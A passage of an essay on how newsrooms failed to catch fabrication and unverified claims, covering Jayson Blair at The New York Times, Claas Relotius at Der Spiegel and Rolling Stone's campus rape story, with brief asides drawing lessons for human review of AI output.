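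Maier's rates also suggest roughly how little warning a newspaper might get about a reporter like Blair. At those rates, 36 flawed articles would lead to about four correction requests and fewer than one correction. The comparison is imperfect because Maier's rates come from minor errors in local papers. Invented interviews might provoke more anger, but the supposed interviewees may also be less likely to look for the story.

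A high number of corrections is hard to interpret. The Times printed about one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate attributes much of the rise to the paper's efforts to invite corrections by email and phone, and argues that the paper deserves more praise than criticism for it.

### The Siegal Committee

After the investigation, the paper set up a committee under Allan Siegal, an assistant managing editor, to find out how its newsroom had allowed this to happen. Accounts of the committee's size differ, partly because it grew. The Associated Press' *Times names committee for probe* lists 20 staff members and two outsiders at the start, which makes 23 with Siegal. By July there were three outsiders, and Nieman Reports gives a total of 25 people. But Joann Byrd, one of the outsiders, told PBS NewsHour that the three of them had worked with 25 people from the Times, which makes 28, the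 total in most news reports from the time.

The initial members included Landman and Sheila Rule, the recruiter who had hired Blair, so some were examining events they had taken part in. The three outsiders led the interviews about Blair and wrote a separate section on him. They identified six "choke points" at which the paper could have stopped him, according to Associated Press' *NY Times announces plans to hire three new editors* (2003). The first, much like the Post's failure with Janet Cooke, was that nobody had discovered that Blair had no college degree. Another was his assignment to the sniper story. The paper also gave him a merit raise during the months he was fabricating.

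The committee blamed a "failure to communicate" among editors and wrote that "silos had replaced sharing". The outsiders also criticised a pattern of "tough supervision and lenient forgiveness". Blair's treatment after Landman's memo fits this pattern. His copy became cleaner under close supervision, and the paper then rewarded him with harder assignments and more freedom.

Raines and Boyd resigned in June. Bill Keller, the new executive editor, created three posts when the report came out in July. A standards editor would help staff with accuracy and ethics, and another senior editor would oversee hiring and careers. A public editor, or ombudsman, would examine readers' complaints and publish independent commentaries. Daniel Okrent, a former editor of Life magazine, took that job in the autumn.

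The investigation had already shown why such a post might be useful. The reporters were examining their own bosses, and Raines refused their request for an email asking all staff to cooperate. The reporters also wanted a guarantee that neither he nor Boyd would see the article before publication, and cited Green's report on Cooke as a precedent. Siegal replied that the Times had no ombudsman and that the executive editor would decide how to edit the story. Raines eventually agreed not to read it unless a last-minute need arose.

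Keller gave the public editor more protection than that, but not complete independence. The public editor would have a one-year contract and report directly to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Times to Add Ombudsman to Its Staff*. PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Creates New Public Editor Position* (2003) quotes a memo in which Keller explained that the paper had long resisted the idea because its editors feared "nit-picking and navel-gazing" and, worst of all, that an ombudsman would "absolve other editors of their responsibility" to readers.

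### What the 2005 report accepted and rejected

Keller later asked a second committee, again under Siegal, to look for further ways to earn readers' trust. Its members tested the paper's feedback email addresses, "with dismal results". In their May 2005 report, they concluded that The New York Times still made it harder than any other major American newspaper for readers to reach a responsible person. By then the paper had had a public editor for well over a year. The committee proposed a link on every online article for writing to the reporter, and a form to guide readers through reporting an error.

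The committee advised reporters to confirm facts and quotations with sources before publication, a practice some called "bulletproofing", but it set limits. Sources would not usually see the whole article, and reporters had to make clear from the start that sources could not rewrite quotations or take remarks off the record afterwards. Such checks would probably prevent many of the wrong titles and ages documented in Maier's studies, but Blair could have lied about making the calls.

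The committee proposed a database of corrections for errors that still got through. Whoever was responsible would fill in a form explaining how the mistake happened and how to avoid it, and an editor would look for patterns. If several desks kept misspelling names in captions, for example, the paper could change how it sent captions to copy editors. The committee insisted that nobody should use the database to rank staff by their errors, because this would cause resentment and make people less willing to help reduce mistakes.

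That concern is reasonable, but Blair's personal record was one of the few warnings that anyone at the paper had noticed. The proposal partly allowed for this by letting department heads see the names in the database. An editor taking on a reporter from another desk could then have checked the reporter's history instead of relying on a colleague to mention it, though the database would still have contained only reported errors.

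The committee considered sending questionnaires to people in the news, as several other papers did, but decided against it. It thought questionnaires would be hard to run consistently, and feared they would undercut reporters and invite dishonest sources to challenge accurate quotations. It preferred to let reporters decide for themselves whether to ask for feedback.

This was probably the committee's weakest decision. Using questionnaires, Maier found errors in 1,220 stories, about nine times the number of sources who had asked for a correction on their own. The questionnaires also went directly to sources, whereas the committee's alternative left the reporter in control. Tillinghast's finding partly supports the fear of endless disputes, but an editor could avoid most of them by asking only whether and where the reporter had spoken to the person, which Anguiano could have answered in a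 minute.

### Whether more safeguards create new failures

The first Siegal Committee hoped to guarantee that "never again can a rogue journalist exploit our disconnectedness". Nieman Reports' *The Siegal Committee Report* uses normal accident theory to argue that the committee's recommendations could cause new trouble. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who set out the theory in 1984, argued that some accidents are inevitable in organisations that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect each other in ways nobody expects. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene.

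A safeguard is part of the system too, so it can fail or interact badly with other parts. For instance, engineers added an escape hatch to the Mercury spacecraft for safety, and its accidental opening led to the loss of a capsule. The Nieman Reports essay counts well over 100 recommendations from the various committees at the Times. It compares this to a family whose car's brakes, steering and accelerator have failed, and who respond by having the whole car rebuilt with untested parts.

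Blair's case offers some support for this argument. "Tough love" was a safeguard, and its apparent success made editors less careful with him. At the Post, Milton Coleman had counted on other editors to catch what he missed, and they assumed he knew who Jimmy was. Keller's worry that editors would leave readers' interests to an ombudsman was about the same danger.

But the theory fits newsrooms less well than it fits nuclear plants. A breaking story may leave no time for another check, but a feature about a soldier's mother can usually wait a day. Blair was also deceiving his editors, and the companion essay accepts that this was no accident in the ordinary sense. The Times failed mostly because people who each knew something did not share it. Telling a new editor about a reporter's record adds little complexity and closes one of the gaps that Blair used.

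The essay's example also suggests a simpler problem. The paper already knew that it relied too heavily on unnamed sources, but it kept doing so out of habit. Ten days after the Siegal report, it published a front-page story about trailers found in Iraq that contained at least a dozen anonymous statements. The essay's remedy was to refuse to print stories that broke the rules, which requires no new committee or procedure.

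A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that training, backup systems and a strong culture can greatly reduce accidents. Its usual example is the aircraft carrier, where crews rehearse emergencies until everyone knows what to do. The companion essay doubts that newspapers could copy this, for example by holding weekly plagiarism drills. That seems right, but a newspaper doesn't need military discipline to phone a sample of sources after publication. The objection is a good argument against adopting 100 measures at once, but it is much weaker against a few checks that bring in independent evidence. The essay presents it as a suspicion and does not measure whether the changes at the Times caused any new failures.

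### The end of the public editor

Six people served as public editor before the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., abolished the post in May 2017. He told staff in a memo that readers on social media and across the internet had together become a more vigilant and forceful watchdog than one person could be. He argued that the paper should listen to all of them instead of channelling their complaints through a single office. The paper planned to open many more articles to comments and had set up a Reader Center to improve its contact with the public.

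Online readers can provide some of the scrutiny that the paper needed in 2003. A reader who recognises a copied paragraph can publish both versions within minutes, without knowing whom to phone. But a public editor could also question the journalists involved and publish their answers in the paper, while outsiders can only hope for a response. Neither does much to help someone like Anguiano, who had not seen the article, unless the paper contacts her.

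## Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel: a large fact-checking department that missed years of invention

On 19 December 2018 the German news magazine Der Spiegel announced that Claas Relotius, one of its reporters, had been inventing people, scenes and interviews for years. Relotius was 33 and had won about 40 awards. The magazine and its website had published roughly 60 articles he wrote or contributed to. Unlike the newspapers that employed Janet Cooke and Jayson Blair, Der Spiegel had a department that checked articles before publication.

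The magazine asked three journalists to investigate: Brigitte Fehrle, a former editor of the Berliner Zeitung; Stefan Weigel, Der Spiegel's new head of news; and Clemens Höges, a longtime Spiegel journalist. Their final report, *Der Fall Relotius* (Der Spiegel, 2019), is the fullest account of the case. Relotius declined to speak to them, so it gives only the newsroom's side. Höges was also examining events he had taken part in, because an editor had asked him that December to look into the accusations. He left the commission in April, after becoming one of the magazine's editors-in-chief. The report is still severe, and the magazine's managers admit in their preface that it paints a devastating picture.

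### One checker for stories from anywhere

Der Spiegel's checking department, Dokumentation, had about 80 staff, of whom about 50 verified articles. Most specialised in a field such as economics or foreign affairs, often with a doctorate in it, according to Digiday. They could search an archive that went back to the magazine's first issue in 1947 and grew by about 60,000 articles a week. A 2008 University of Hamburg paper counted 1,153 corrections by the department in a single issue, so it caught many ordinary mistakes.

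Der Spiegel's fact-checking was much weaker against invention because its checkers did not contact the people in a story. A spokesman confirmed this to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019). Checkers compared the text with archives, databases and whatever the writer gave them. If a claim came from a private conversation, they usually had only the writer's own material to check it against.

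Relotius also worked for the one section that the specialists did not normally check. The Society section published reportage, long narrative features built from scenes the reporter had witnessed or reconstructed. It had grown out of Spiegel Reporter, a separate magazine that closed in 2001, and the magazine's checker moved with it. From then on he verified the section's reportage from any country and on any subject, helped only by a part-time colleague. These stories therefore came close to single-reviewer sign-off, even though the department had 80 people. Other checkers said that he rarely asked the specialists for help. They also noticed that his manuscripts came back "white", with hardly any corrections, and they could not tell what he had checked because he settled most questions orally.

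Successive editors and heads of the department knew about this arrangement and did not change it. Checkers also did not have to verify descriptions of places and social settings in reportage as thoroughly as they verified news. They sometimes had only four hours to check a long article, though reporters could spend weeks on one.

Höges argued shortly after the exposure that a checker can't fully verify what a man did one night in the desert. That is true, but many of the inventions were easier to check. Relotius claimed to have interviewed the parents of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, and DW's *Der Spiegel files suit against fallen star* (2018) points out that one phone call might have exposed such lies. When he said he had forgotten or mislaid recordings, his editors accepted it. The department's managers concluded in January 2019 that very careful checking could have led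 them to the fabrications if the checkers had been sceptical of him from the start. The recheck of his work found many plain factual errors that the Society checker had missed, and the commission thought these errors together might have changed how people judged the articles.

### How Relotius managed the people who might catch him

Relotius told the checker where to look. He would ask for a second look at a minor point, saying he was unsure of it, then add that another passage needed no search because the local police had given it to him. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to confirm, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on location. The request made him look careful and used up the checker's time, and the reassurance kept the riskier claim from being checked. A reviewer who lets an AI model indicate which of its own statements need checking also lets the source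 decide what gets checked.

He was just as careful with his editors, telling them early about his research and its setbacks. In May 2017 he apologized for the style of a draft he sent in and explained that he had been cautious about describing people's thoughts because he did not want to speculate. Colleagues knew him as modest, friendly and full of doubts about his own work. Some experienced reporters had wondered how someone so young kept finding such extraordinary stories, but they mostly decided he was better or luckier than they were.

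He also forged evidence, as Stephen Glass had. Columbia Journalism Review reports that he set up email addresses and Facebook accounts for invented sources and passed them to editors and checkers.

Relotius also risked being caught by readers who knew his subjects. In July 2018 a reader with expert knowledge of the death penalty sent him a marked-up copy of his article about a woman who witnessed executions in the United States. The reader suspected that he had made the story up. He replied the next day, thanked her for her detailed reading and said that he still had more questions than answers. She later wrote that she had believed him partly because he worked for Der Spiegel. According to her, her objections never reached the section's editors or the letters desk.

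If a critical letter reached the magazine by another route, he often managed to stop its publication. He told the letters desk that he was "clearly against" printing one about his Kaepernick article, and nobody overruled him. He also tried to influence whether and how the magazine published at least six articles online or in English. Most of his stories took place outside Germany, so a translation would have let the people in them read what he had written. According to DW, a Turkish photographer who had worked with him on a story about two Syrian orphans couldn't read the German text, and learned only much later that it falsely described the children as siblings.

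### Stories that matched what editors wanted

Reading for plausibility helped Relotius, because his stories were so close to what his editors had hoped to get. Before the article that led to his exposure, the head of the Society section, Matthias Geyer, emailed the two reporters a description of the characters he wanted. One was a woman with a child, ideally from a desperately poor country, who had put her hopes in a new life in the United States. The other was a man on the American side of the border who had voted for Donald Trump and was looking forward to the migrants' arrival. With the right people, Geyer wrote, it would be "the story of the year". Some staff told the commission that such detailed instructions were unusual.

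A reporter can invent a person who fits a brief like this exactly, which real people rarely do. Dirk Kurbjuweit, a senior editor, had once commissioned an article from Relotius, named people for him to contact and supervised the work. The result disappointed Kurbjuweit. It lacked the usual storytelling and was "not a real Relotius". This is only one case, and Kurbjuweit recalled it after the scandal, but it suggests that Relotius's work became ordinary when somebody else knew his sources.

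Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, remembered doubting two of the articles. One was an interview with Traute Lafrenz, a member of the White Rose resistance group, who was nearly 100 and living in the United States. He wondered why she would comment on current German politics. The other opened with a prison scene in Iraq that seemed too perfect to him. Both articles mentioned the doubt he had, which reassured him. He said later that he should have asked whether Lafrenz had approved the interview.

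The commission also blamed the way journalists had learned to write reportage. At one training school, a course had included a session on whether cheating and inventing were allowed. The school's former managing director said well-known reporters came as guests and usually accepted composite characters or invented first-hand observations, at least up to a point. This did not amount to permission to fake a whole story, but it made faked stories harder for editors to recognise.

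### The reader's email and the television crew

The commission found three clear warnings from 2015 to 2018, any of which could in theory have stopped Relotius.

A reader sent the first warning on 11 November 2015. Relotius had written about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase for years. The reader, an editor of specialist magazines, checked the article with a Google search and emailed a list of its errors to the editor-in-chief's office. The office forwarded the email that day to Brinkbäumer and Geyer. Neither asked Dokumentation to look into it, and the reader never got a reply.

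Brinkbäumer said he had passed the email on and asked the section to answer it, but admitted he had not checked whether anyone did. Geyer could not remember the email and no longer had it in his account, although the IT department considered it practically certain that it had arrived. Der Spiegel did not track replies to readers' letters, so nobody noticed that this one had gone unanswered.

This email was limited evidence that Relotius invented people. Rawlins and the shell were real, and he had spoken to her briefly by phone. He had apparently copied the most dramatic details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was live. A check would have shown that he copied without verifying, which was a good reason to look at his other articles.

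The second warning came from inside the company. In February 2017 the magazine published "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), about two Iraqi brothers whom the Islamic State had trained as suicide bombers. That April a crew from Spiegel TV, the group's television company, went to Iraq to film one of them, "Nadim". They found him, but his name was Mahmud, he was in a different prison and the other boy was apparently not his brother. Contrary to the article, he also wanted to go home to his family in Mosul.

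A senior colleague at Spiegel TV was certain he had mentioned the discrepancies "in passing" to someone in charge of the Society section, but he couldn't remember whom. The section's managers said they hadn't known. Someone must have told Relotius, because he came to the editing room and talked the crew through the contradictions. At his request, the film's author changed the boy's name to "Nadim", reasoning that this was often a sensible way to protect children. The film was accurate, so its makers did not think it was their job to investigate the article.

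Other warning signs were public. In 2014 the Swiss magazine NZZ Folio printed a correction to a Relotius piece about a Finnish hairdresser and stopped working with him. Der Spiegel could have found this online before hiring him. In April 2017 Michele Anderson, who lived in Fergus Falls, Minnesota, tweeted at Der Spiegel about his portrait of her town. She asked why he had spent time there "if he was just going to write fiction", but nobody at the magazine noticed the tweet.

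### A check that somebody else had supposedly done

The Spiegel TV crew also left the matter alone because they assumed that Dokumentation had already verified the article. The checker had passed it, but without meeting "Nadim". The crew deferred to his approval even though they had better evidence than he did, having met "Nadim" themselves.

Something similar may have happened on the jury of the Nannen Prize, a leading German journalism award. Christian Krug, then editor of the magazine Stern, told the commission that jurors had asked whether everything in the article about the Syrian orphans could be true, and that Brinkbäumer, also a juror, had answered that Dokumentation had checked it. Brinkbäumer denied that anyone had questioned the article's truth in his presence. The head of the Henri Nannen School supported him, saying the jurors had only found the story too smooth and objected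 to how it narrated the children's thoughts. Krug then qualified his account, so this exchange is much less certain than the one at Spiegel TV.

Some editors seemed to believe that Dokumentation and the lawyers were mainly responsible for making articles accurate. One checker told the commission that "two or three people" would have no chance as journalists elsewhere without the department. Other checkers described pressure just before printing to change a sentence just enough that it was no longer wrong. These complaints are anonymous and come from one side of an old rivalry, but the commission heard them from several checkers.

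The Society section's checker relied on the writer. On 14 November 2018 Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter, sent the checker evidence that parts of an article under review were false. The checker phoned the next day and said that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. So when editors trusted an article because Dokumentation had passed it, they were often relying on Relotius's own word.

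Checking by colleagues might have broken this circle, but the Society section was isolated. Other departments said it often refused to let them see articles in their own fields before publication, and many editors told the commission they no longer read the section at all. The section's staff rejected the criticism. People across the magazine were also reluctant to report careless colleagues, and several said they did not want to denounce anyone. The commission replied that this confused quality control with mistrust.

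### Moreno's evidence, November and December 2018

Moreno questioned the article "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border"). He had followed migrants through Mexico for it, while Relotius supposedly joined an armed militia that hunted them in Arizona. Moreno had wanted to write the story alone. After arguing with Geyer about it, he had apologised and blamed his attitude on vanity, so his editors could easily see him as a jealous rival. At The Washington Post, Milton Coleman had dismissed Courtland Milloy's doubts about Cooke as jealousy.

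On 13 November Moreno sent Relotius a list of problems with the draft and copied Geyer. He was still impressed that Relotius had gained access to the militia, since a photographer who had worked in the area for 20 years never had. The next day he saw the pictures laid out with the text and spent the night searching. He found that The New York Times had identified the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger as Chris Maloof. The photograph dated from 2016. An American journalist had also infiltrated a militia whose members used strikingly similar code names.

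Moreno did not yet suspect a large fraud. He told Domagała-Pereira, in *Rozmowa z dziennikarzem, który zdemaskował nagradzanego kolegę z „Der Spiegel”*, that he first thought he was on the trail of a great stupidity. He sent the checker his findings in confidence that evening. The checker later said that Moreno had told him to throw the email away, which would have made it awkward to raise the matter with an editor. But the checker could have looked up Maloof's name without revealing who had told him to. He had the evidence before the article appeared in the digital edition on 16 November.

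That afternoon Moreno told Geyer by phone that Relotius had falsified his parts of the article. Geyer recalled answering that Moreno was either executing a colleague or executing himself. Moreno instead remembered Geyer talking about destroying a talented young colleague's life, and came away thinking he had been sacked. Geyer told Ullrich Fichtner, who had discovered Relotius and was about to become one of the magazine's editors-in-chief. They agreed to wait for Moreno's evidence in writing.

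The email arrived on Sunday 18 November, with pictures that showed the conflicting names and a link to Maloof's Instagram profile. Fichtner later said it was hard to follow, but the commission thought the accusation of fraud was clear enough. It noted that an editor could simply have messaged Maloof or phoned the photographer.

Instead, on Monday morning, Moreno's email went to Relotius with a request for a written response, so Relotius now knew exactly what evidence he had to explain away. He answered on Tuesday, but nobody showed Moreno the answer for almost three weeks. Relotius was about to go on holiday, so the editors put off a meeting until December. The commission criticised the section most strongly for doing no research of its own, which it should have done even if it believed Relotius was innocent.

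Moreno, a freelancer whom the magazine could drop at almost any time, did the research himself and paid for this part of the work. While in the United States for the sports section, he drove about 700 kilometres from Las Vegas to Arizona with a photographer. On 30 November he showed a picture of Relotius to Tim Foley, a militia leader who appeared in the story as "Nailer". Foley had never met Relotius, and went through the article detail by detail in a 29-minute video.

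On the same day, twelve days after Moreno's written evidence, Der Spiegel published a cover story on climate change whose opening, ending and one middle passage came from Relotius. He claimed to have reported them from Kiribati in the Pacific but had not been there. Geyer said that the accusations concerned only one article at that point and that nobody suspected systematic fraud. Fichtner knew about the Kiribati passages and assumed that someone would talk to the responsible checker. Two members of the existing chief editorial team, Kurbjuweit and Susanne Beyer, could have held back the story, but nobody told them about the suspicion until 17 December.

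Geyer's explanation is hard to accept. By his own account, he had concluded on 16 November that either Relotius was a fraud or Moreno was slandering him. He could have asked Relotius for a boarding pass, or cut three passages from a long article, without deciding which was true.

The evidence grew much stronger in early December. Foley's wife, Jan, emailed Relotius on 3 December to ask how he could write about the militia without having been there. The next day Maloof told Moreno on camera that he did not know Relotius either, and held up the backs of his hands to show that they lacked the tattoos described in the article. Fichtner had the videos by 8 December and confronted Relotius on Sunday the 9th. Relotius admitted it looked bad for him. He then showed the editors a version of Jan Foley's email on his phone that he had altered to make it seem to confirm an interview with her husband.

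The forgery worked for a time. On Monday Fichtner told Moreno that he was an interested party and questioned his videos, later explaining that he could not know what had happened before the camera started. He also accused Moreno of vaguely threatening to go public, which Moreno denied. Fichtner had some reason for caution, since Moreno's witnesses were armed men who might have had legal reasons to lie. But he gave more weight to an email on Relotius's phone than to two people speaking on camera.

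Moreno now saw the supposed replies from Relotius's sources for the first time, including one from a militiaman called "Luger". Moreno had a friend create an almost identical email address and write to the newsroom as Luger, saying that everything Relotius told them was true and that "we killed three Mexicans today". The test showed that an email address was weak evidence of a sender's identity, though it didn't prove who had written the original email.

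On 11 December Moreno emailed the editors, suggesting that they search Relotius's work account for Jan Foley's original message. He also reported that Kaepernick's lawyer denied any interview with the player or his parents. Only this email seems to have seriously shaken Fichtner's belief in Relotius. Özlem Gezer, the section's other remaining manager, whom Geyer had kept out of the meetings, went to see Relotius on the night of 12 to 13 December and got him to talk. Hours later, with the works council and the personnel department present, the magazine opened his account and found Foley's genuine email. Relotius confessed that afternoon.

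The search of the reporter's account that settled the matter took less than a day. It required consent from the company and its works council, which was a good reason not to do it because of a single phone call. But Der Spiegel could have messaged Maloof on 18 November without anyone's consent.

### What Der Spiegel changed

The magazine's checkers and editors then reviewed all of Relotius's articles, re-reporting some from the beginning and spot-checking others, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019). Relotius's lawyer said his client was in no condition to answer questions, and two later requests received no reply. This slowed the work, but unlike The New Republic with Glass, Der Spiegel did not depend on the fabricator's admissions. Fehrle recalls in *The Relotius Scandal* that almost all the texts proved incorrect or completely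 false.

The commission found one other fabricator, who had written more than 40 articles for the magazine and its website, two of them with serious inventions. One of the two, published online in 2010, reworked a 1958 Spiegel article about football at sea that was in the magazine's own archive, changing Swedish ships to Norwegian ones. The commission also described articles in which each fact was roughly right but the story was misleading. One reporter told his search for a man in the Amazon as an adventure, but left out that he had run into the man in a shopping centre on the first day. A checker who verified each claim separately could have passed that article.

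The fact-checker for the Society section left the magazine at his own request. Geyer and Fichtner gave up the senior posts they were due to take and moved to "special tasks". One editor-in-chief said that neither was personally responsible for the fraud. Researchers have since examined this division of blame.

Der Spiegel quickly stopped relying on a single checker for its Society section and sent the section's articles to specialists. The commission also proposed that reporters document their research completely, photograph the people in their stories, keep contact details and be able to prove they had visited the places they described. Interviews would need either the subject's approval or a recording. The magazine would keep this material for at least two years. Section heads or checkers, rather than the author, would investigate reported errors.

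The commission also wanted a weekly lottery in which staff would draw a page number at random and give the article planned for that page an extended check. They would ask for notes, recordings and the phone numbers of everyone involved, including interpreters and drivers. The commission expected that someone like Relotius would then know he would eventually be caught. Because the draw is by page, a long feature is more likely to be picked than a short item. If an issue had 120 pages, a six-page feature would have a 5 percent chance of being picked, and a reporter who invented 14 such features would have about an even chance of having at least one checked.

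But a fabricated story drawn in the lottery could still have passed, because the checkers would get the phone numbers from the writer. Even so, the lottery would have made fabrication considerably harder, since the writer would need photographs, recordings and a driver willing to lie.

A second lottery would choose one article each week that Dokumentation would not check at all. The commission had repeatedly heard that the department made editors lazy, and the lottery was meant to reduce this over-reliance by making every writer work as if nobody would catch their mistakes.

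According to Fehrle, the magazine adopted stricter rules on research, documentation and writing after long discussions. She does not mention either lottery. Three years after the scandal, she thought a case like Relotius's was "actually no longer possible" if staff followed the rules, but added that pessimists might say only that faking now took much more effort. The pessimists' view seems better supported, because Fehrle helped write the recommendations and gives no figures on how often staff follow the rules or what the rules have caught.

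Der Spiegel also set up an ombudsman's office in 2019. SPIEGEL-Gruppe's *Verfahrensordnung Hinweisgebersystem*, the company's complaints procedure, lists the office's members as a journalist from Dokumentation, the head of the legal department and Weigel, who served on the commission and is now an editor on the magazine's central desk. All three work for the company, so the office is less independent than an ombudsman normally is. People who want to remain anonymous can write to an outside lawyer instead.

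The procedure would have helped Moreno in at least two ways. It forbids reprisals against people who report in good faith, even if their suspicion is wrong. It also allows the company to delay telling the accused if doing so would seriously hamper the investigation. On 19 November 2018, Relotius received the evidence against him within a day. But the promise to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months applies only to complaints that are not about journalism.

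A different kind of failure tested the new system in 2022. That summer Der Spiegel reported that a five-year-old Syrian girl had died among 38 refugees stranded on an islet in the Evros, the river between Greece and Turkey. On 19 September the Greek migration minister, whose government was accused of letting her die, challenged the coverage in a letter to the editor-in-chief (Greek Ministry of Migration & Asylum, *Evros Incident*, 2022). The magazine took the articles down about two months later. On 30 December it published a long retraction and admitted that it had "made mistakes", according to Millet News' *Der Spiegel retracts story on death of stranded Syrian child at Evros* (2023).

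DW's *Greece-Turkey* (2022) rejects the comparison some German media made with Relotius. The refugees existed, they had been stranded, and the girl's parents still said they had buried her on the islet. Greece had closed the border area to independent reporters. Complete research files would have shown that the refugees reported a death, but not whether the girl had died.

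## Rolling Stone's campus rape story: reviewers who saw the gap and published

Rolling Stone, an American magazine known mainly for its music coverage, published "A Rape on Campus" on 19 November 2014. The reporter, Sabrina Rubin Erdely, had taken detailed notes of what a student told her, and a fact-checker had spent four hours on the phone going over the account with the same student. The story was still discredited within 16 days. Several other students at the same university could have contradicted it, but nobody at the magazine had called them.

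The article called the student Jackie. She said seven men had raped her at the Phi Kappa Psi fraternity house at the University of Virginia in September 2012. According to her, a lifeguard she worked with at the university pool had taken her there and directed the attack. The article used her case to accuse the university of neglecting sexual assault and portrayed a dean, Nicole Eramo, as partly responsible.

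Rolling Stone asked Columbia University's journalism school to find out what had gone wrong. The review, Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone’s investigation*, appeared on 5 April 2015. Coronel, Coll and Kravitz wrote it without pay. The magazine gave them 405 pages of Erdely's notes and her recordings, but would not discuss its lawyer's review of the article. They found no evidence that Erdely had invented anything, which separates her from Cooke, Glass, Blair and Relotius. They also rejected lack of money as an explanation, because the magazine had paid for months of reporting and a professional checker.

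### The calls nobody made

Jackie told Erdely that three friends, Ryan, Alex and Kathryn, had met her just after the attack. In the article they argue about whether taking her to hospital would ruin their social lives. Erdely asked Jackie to put her in touch with Ryan, and Jackie later said that he had refused and called the project a "shit show". Ryan Duffin told the Columbia investigators that this conversation never happened. The magazine had relied on Jackie's report of his refusal when it decided not to check her account with him.

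All three friends said they would have talked to Erdely. They would have denied the remarks in the article and told her that Jackie had described a different assault that night. Jackie had also named her date as Haven Monahan, a student in her chemistry class, but the police later found no one of that name. Erdely said Duffin's denial alone would have made her switch to another case. She had only the friends' first names, but the review suggests she could have found the rest through Facebook or other students.

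The lifeguard was harder to find. Jackie used his first name freely but would not give his surname, saying he terrified her. When Erdely asked how else she could learn it, Jackie suggested getting a list of members from the fraternity. Erdely searched online and asked Jackie's friends, without success. On 3 November, with her editors' agreement, she left Jackie a message offering to use a pseudonym and stop looking. A lifeguard with that first name had worked at the pool, but he did not belong to Phi Kappa Psi, and the police found nothing to connect him to an assault. The review concedes that finding him might have taken time and luck.

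Erdely asked the fraternity only whether it could comment on "allegations of gang rape", without mentioning the date, the party or the lifeguard. The university had told the fraternity about a less detailed allegation with a different date, so its officers had little to investigate. After publication, they went through bank records and social media and said there had been no party that night. They also compared their membership lists with the pool's employment records and found no lifeguards. A denial alone would have been weak evidence, because a fraternity accused of gang rape has a strong reason to deny it, but Erdely could have asked to see the records.

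### Why the editors thought they had enough

Sean Woods, the editor in charge of the article, later gave his reasons under oath in *Declaration of Sean Woods in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016). He said that Jackie gave the same facts to Erdely in about 20 hours of interviews and again to the checker. Emails showed that she had reported a sexual assault to Eramo. Emily Renda, who worked for the university, had introduced Jackie to Erdely and mentioned her case in testimony to Congress. Erdely had also checked Jackie's account of a remark by Eramo with another student who was present, and the student confirmed it.

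This was a lot of material, but most of it showed only that Jackie had told other people she was attacked. The checker believed that the university considered the story true, but the university had reached no conclusion. Erdely also knew of two other alleged victims at the same fraternity, but everything she, Renda and the university knew about them came from Jackie. The confirmation of the remark was independent evidence only that it had been made, but Woods treated it as a reason to trust Jackie's reports of conversations that nobody had checked.

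Erdely was also expecting a story of this kind. In her first conversation with Renda, before she spoke to Jackie, she said she wanted a single emblematic case. Renda described Jackie's allegation and warned that her memory might not be perfect. Erdely wrote in her notes, "I tell her that it's totally plausible."

### "Put this on Jackie?"

The fact-checker, Elisabeth Garber-Paul, received the draft on 3 November, the day Erdely offered to stop looking for the lifeguard. Within hours, Garber-Paul asked whether anyone had reached him for comment. Erdely answered, "Unfortunately, the answer is no and no." The exchange appears in *Counter-Statement of Material Facts in Support of Plaintiff's Opposition* (2016), filed by Eramo's lawyers in her later lawsuit. The filing presents one side's case but cites emails and sworn testimony.

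Garber-Paul then noticed that the draft said Ryan, whom the article called "Randall", had declined to be interviewed, yet quoted his "shit show" remark as if the magazine had heard it from him. She wrote "Put this on Jackie?" in the margin and asked if they could confirm it with him. She told the Columbia investigators that she had pressed Woods and Erdely on this. Woods, who had the final say, turned her down. In his declaration he says he wanted to preserve the article's "narrative flow and readability".

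The fact-checker did not take the matter to Coco McPherson, who ran the checking department. McPherson said she had told her staff to come to her when they needed "some muscle", but she also said that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends. McPherson read the final draft herself and raised no objection, so an appeal to her might have achieved little.

At least six people besides Erdely reviewed the article (Woods, Garber-Paul, McPherson, a lawyer, managing editor Will Dana, and publisher Jann Wenner). Woods trusted Erdely's judgment of Jackie. Dana said he "had a faith" that fact-checking would sort out the gaps, and McPherson had faith in everyone involved. Extra editors had not kept "Jimmy's World" from being published either, and an article carried by PCIJ, a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, concludes that adding editors to a story guarantees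 nothing and may make it worse.

Garber-Paul could comment on the story but not block it, so those who received the comments were free to publish anyway. A reviewer with the power to block can hold a text until somebody resolves the objection. Someone who checked an AI model's output with only Garber-Paul's authority could not stop it, and so would not be providing human review.

A veto might not have been enough, though, because Garber-Paul believed Jackie. She testified at the trial that she had thought everything in the article "absolutely accurate", according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Day 8*. If Woods had accepted her edit, readers would have learned that the quotation came from Jackie, but the rest of the account would probably still have appeared. A rule against publishing damaging claims about people nobody has contacted would have been more useful, because Garber-Paul could have enforced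 it while still believing Jackie. The review says the outcome "would almost certainly have changed" if the checking department had understood that leaving out the friends was unacceptable.

Taking the dispute to Dana might not have helped. He told the Columbia investigators that he would have acted "very aggressively" on any discrepancy, and that he hadn't known the lifeguard's full name was missing. Woods later swore that he and Dana had discussed the missing name and agreed to go ahead.

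### How the article hid what was missing

The early drafts disclosed more about the sourcing than the published article did. In the first, Erdely included a note to her editors that the friends' conversation was all from Jackie's point of view. Woods says he replaced this with "Jackie recalls", which he thought made the source clear. The second draft included a sentence saying that Jackie had refused to give the lifeguard's full name. Woods took it out to move it closer to the beginning, but couldn't find a good place for it and left it out.

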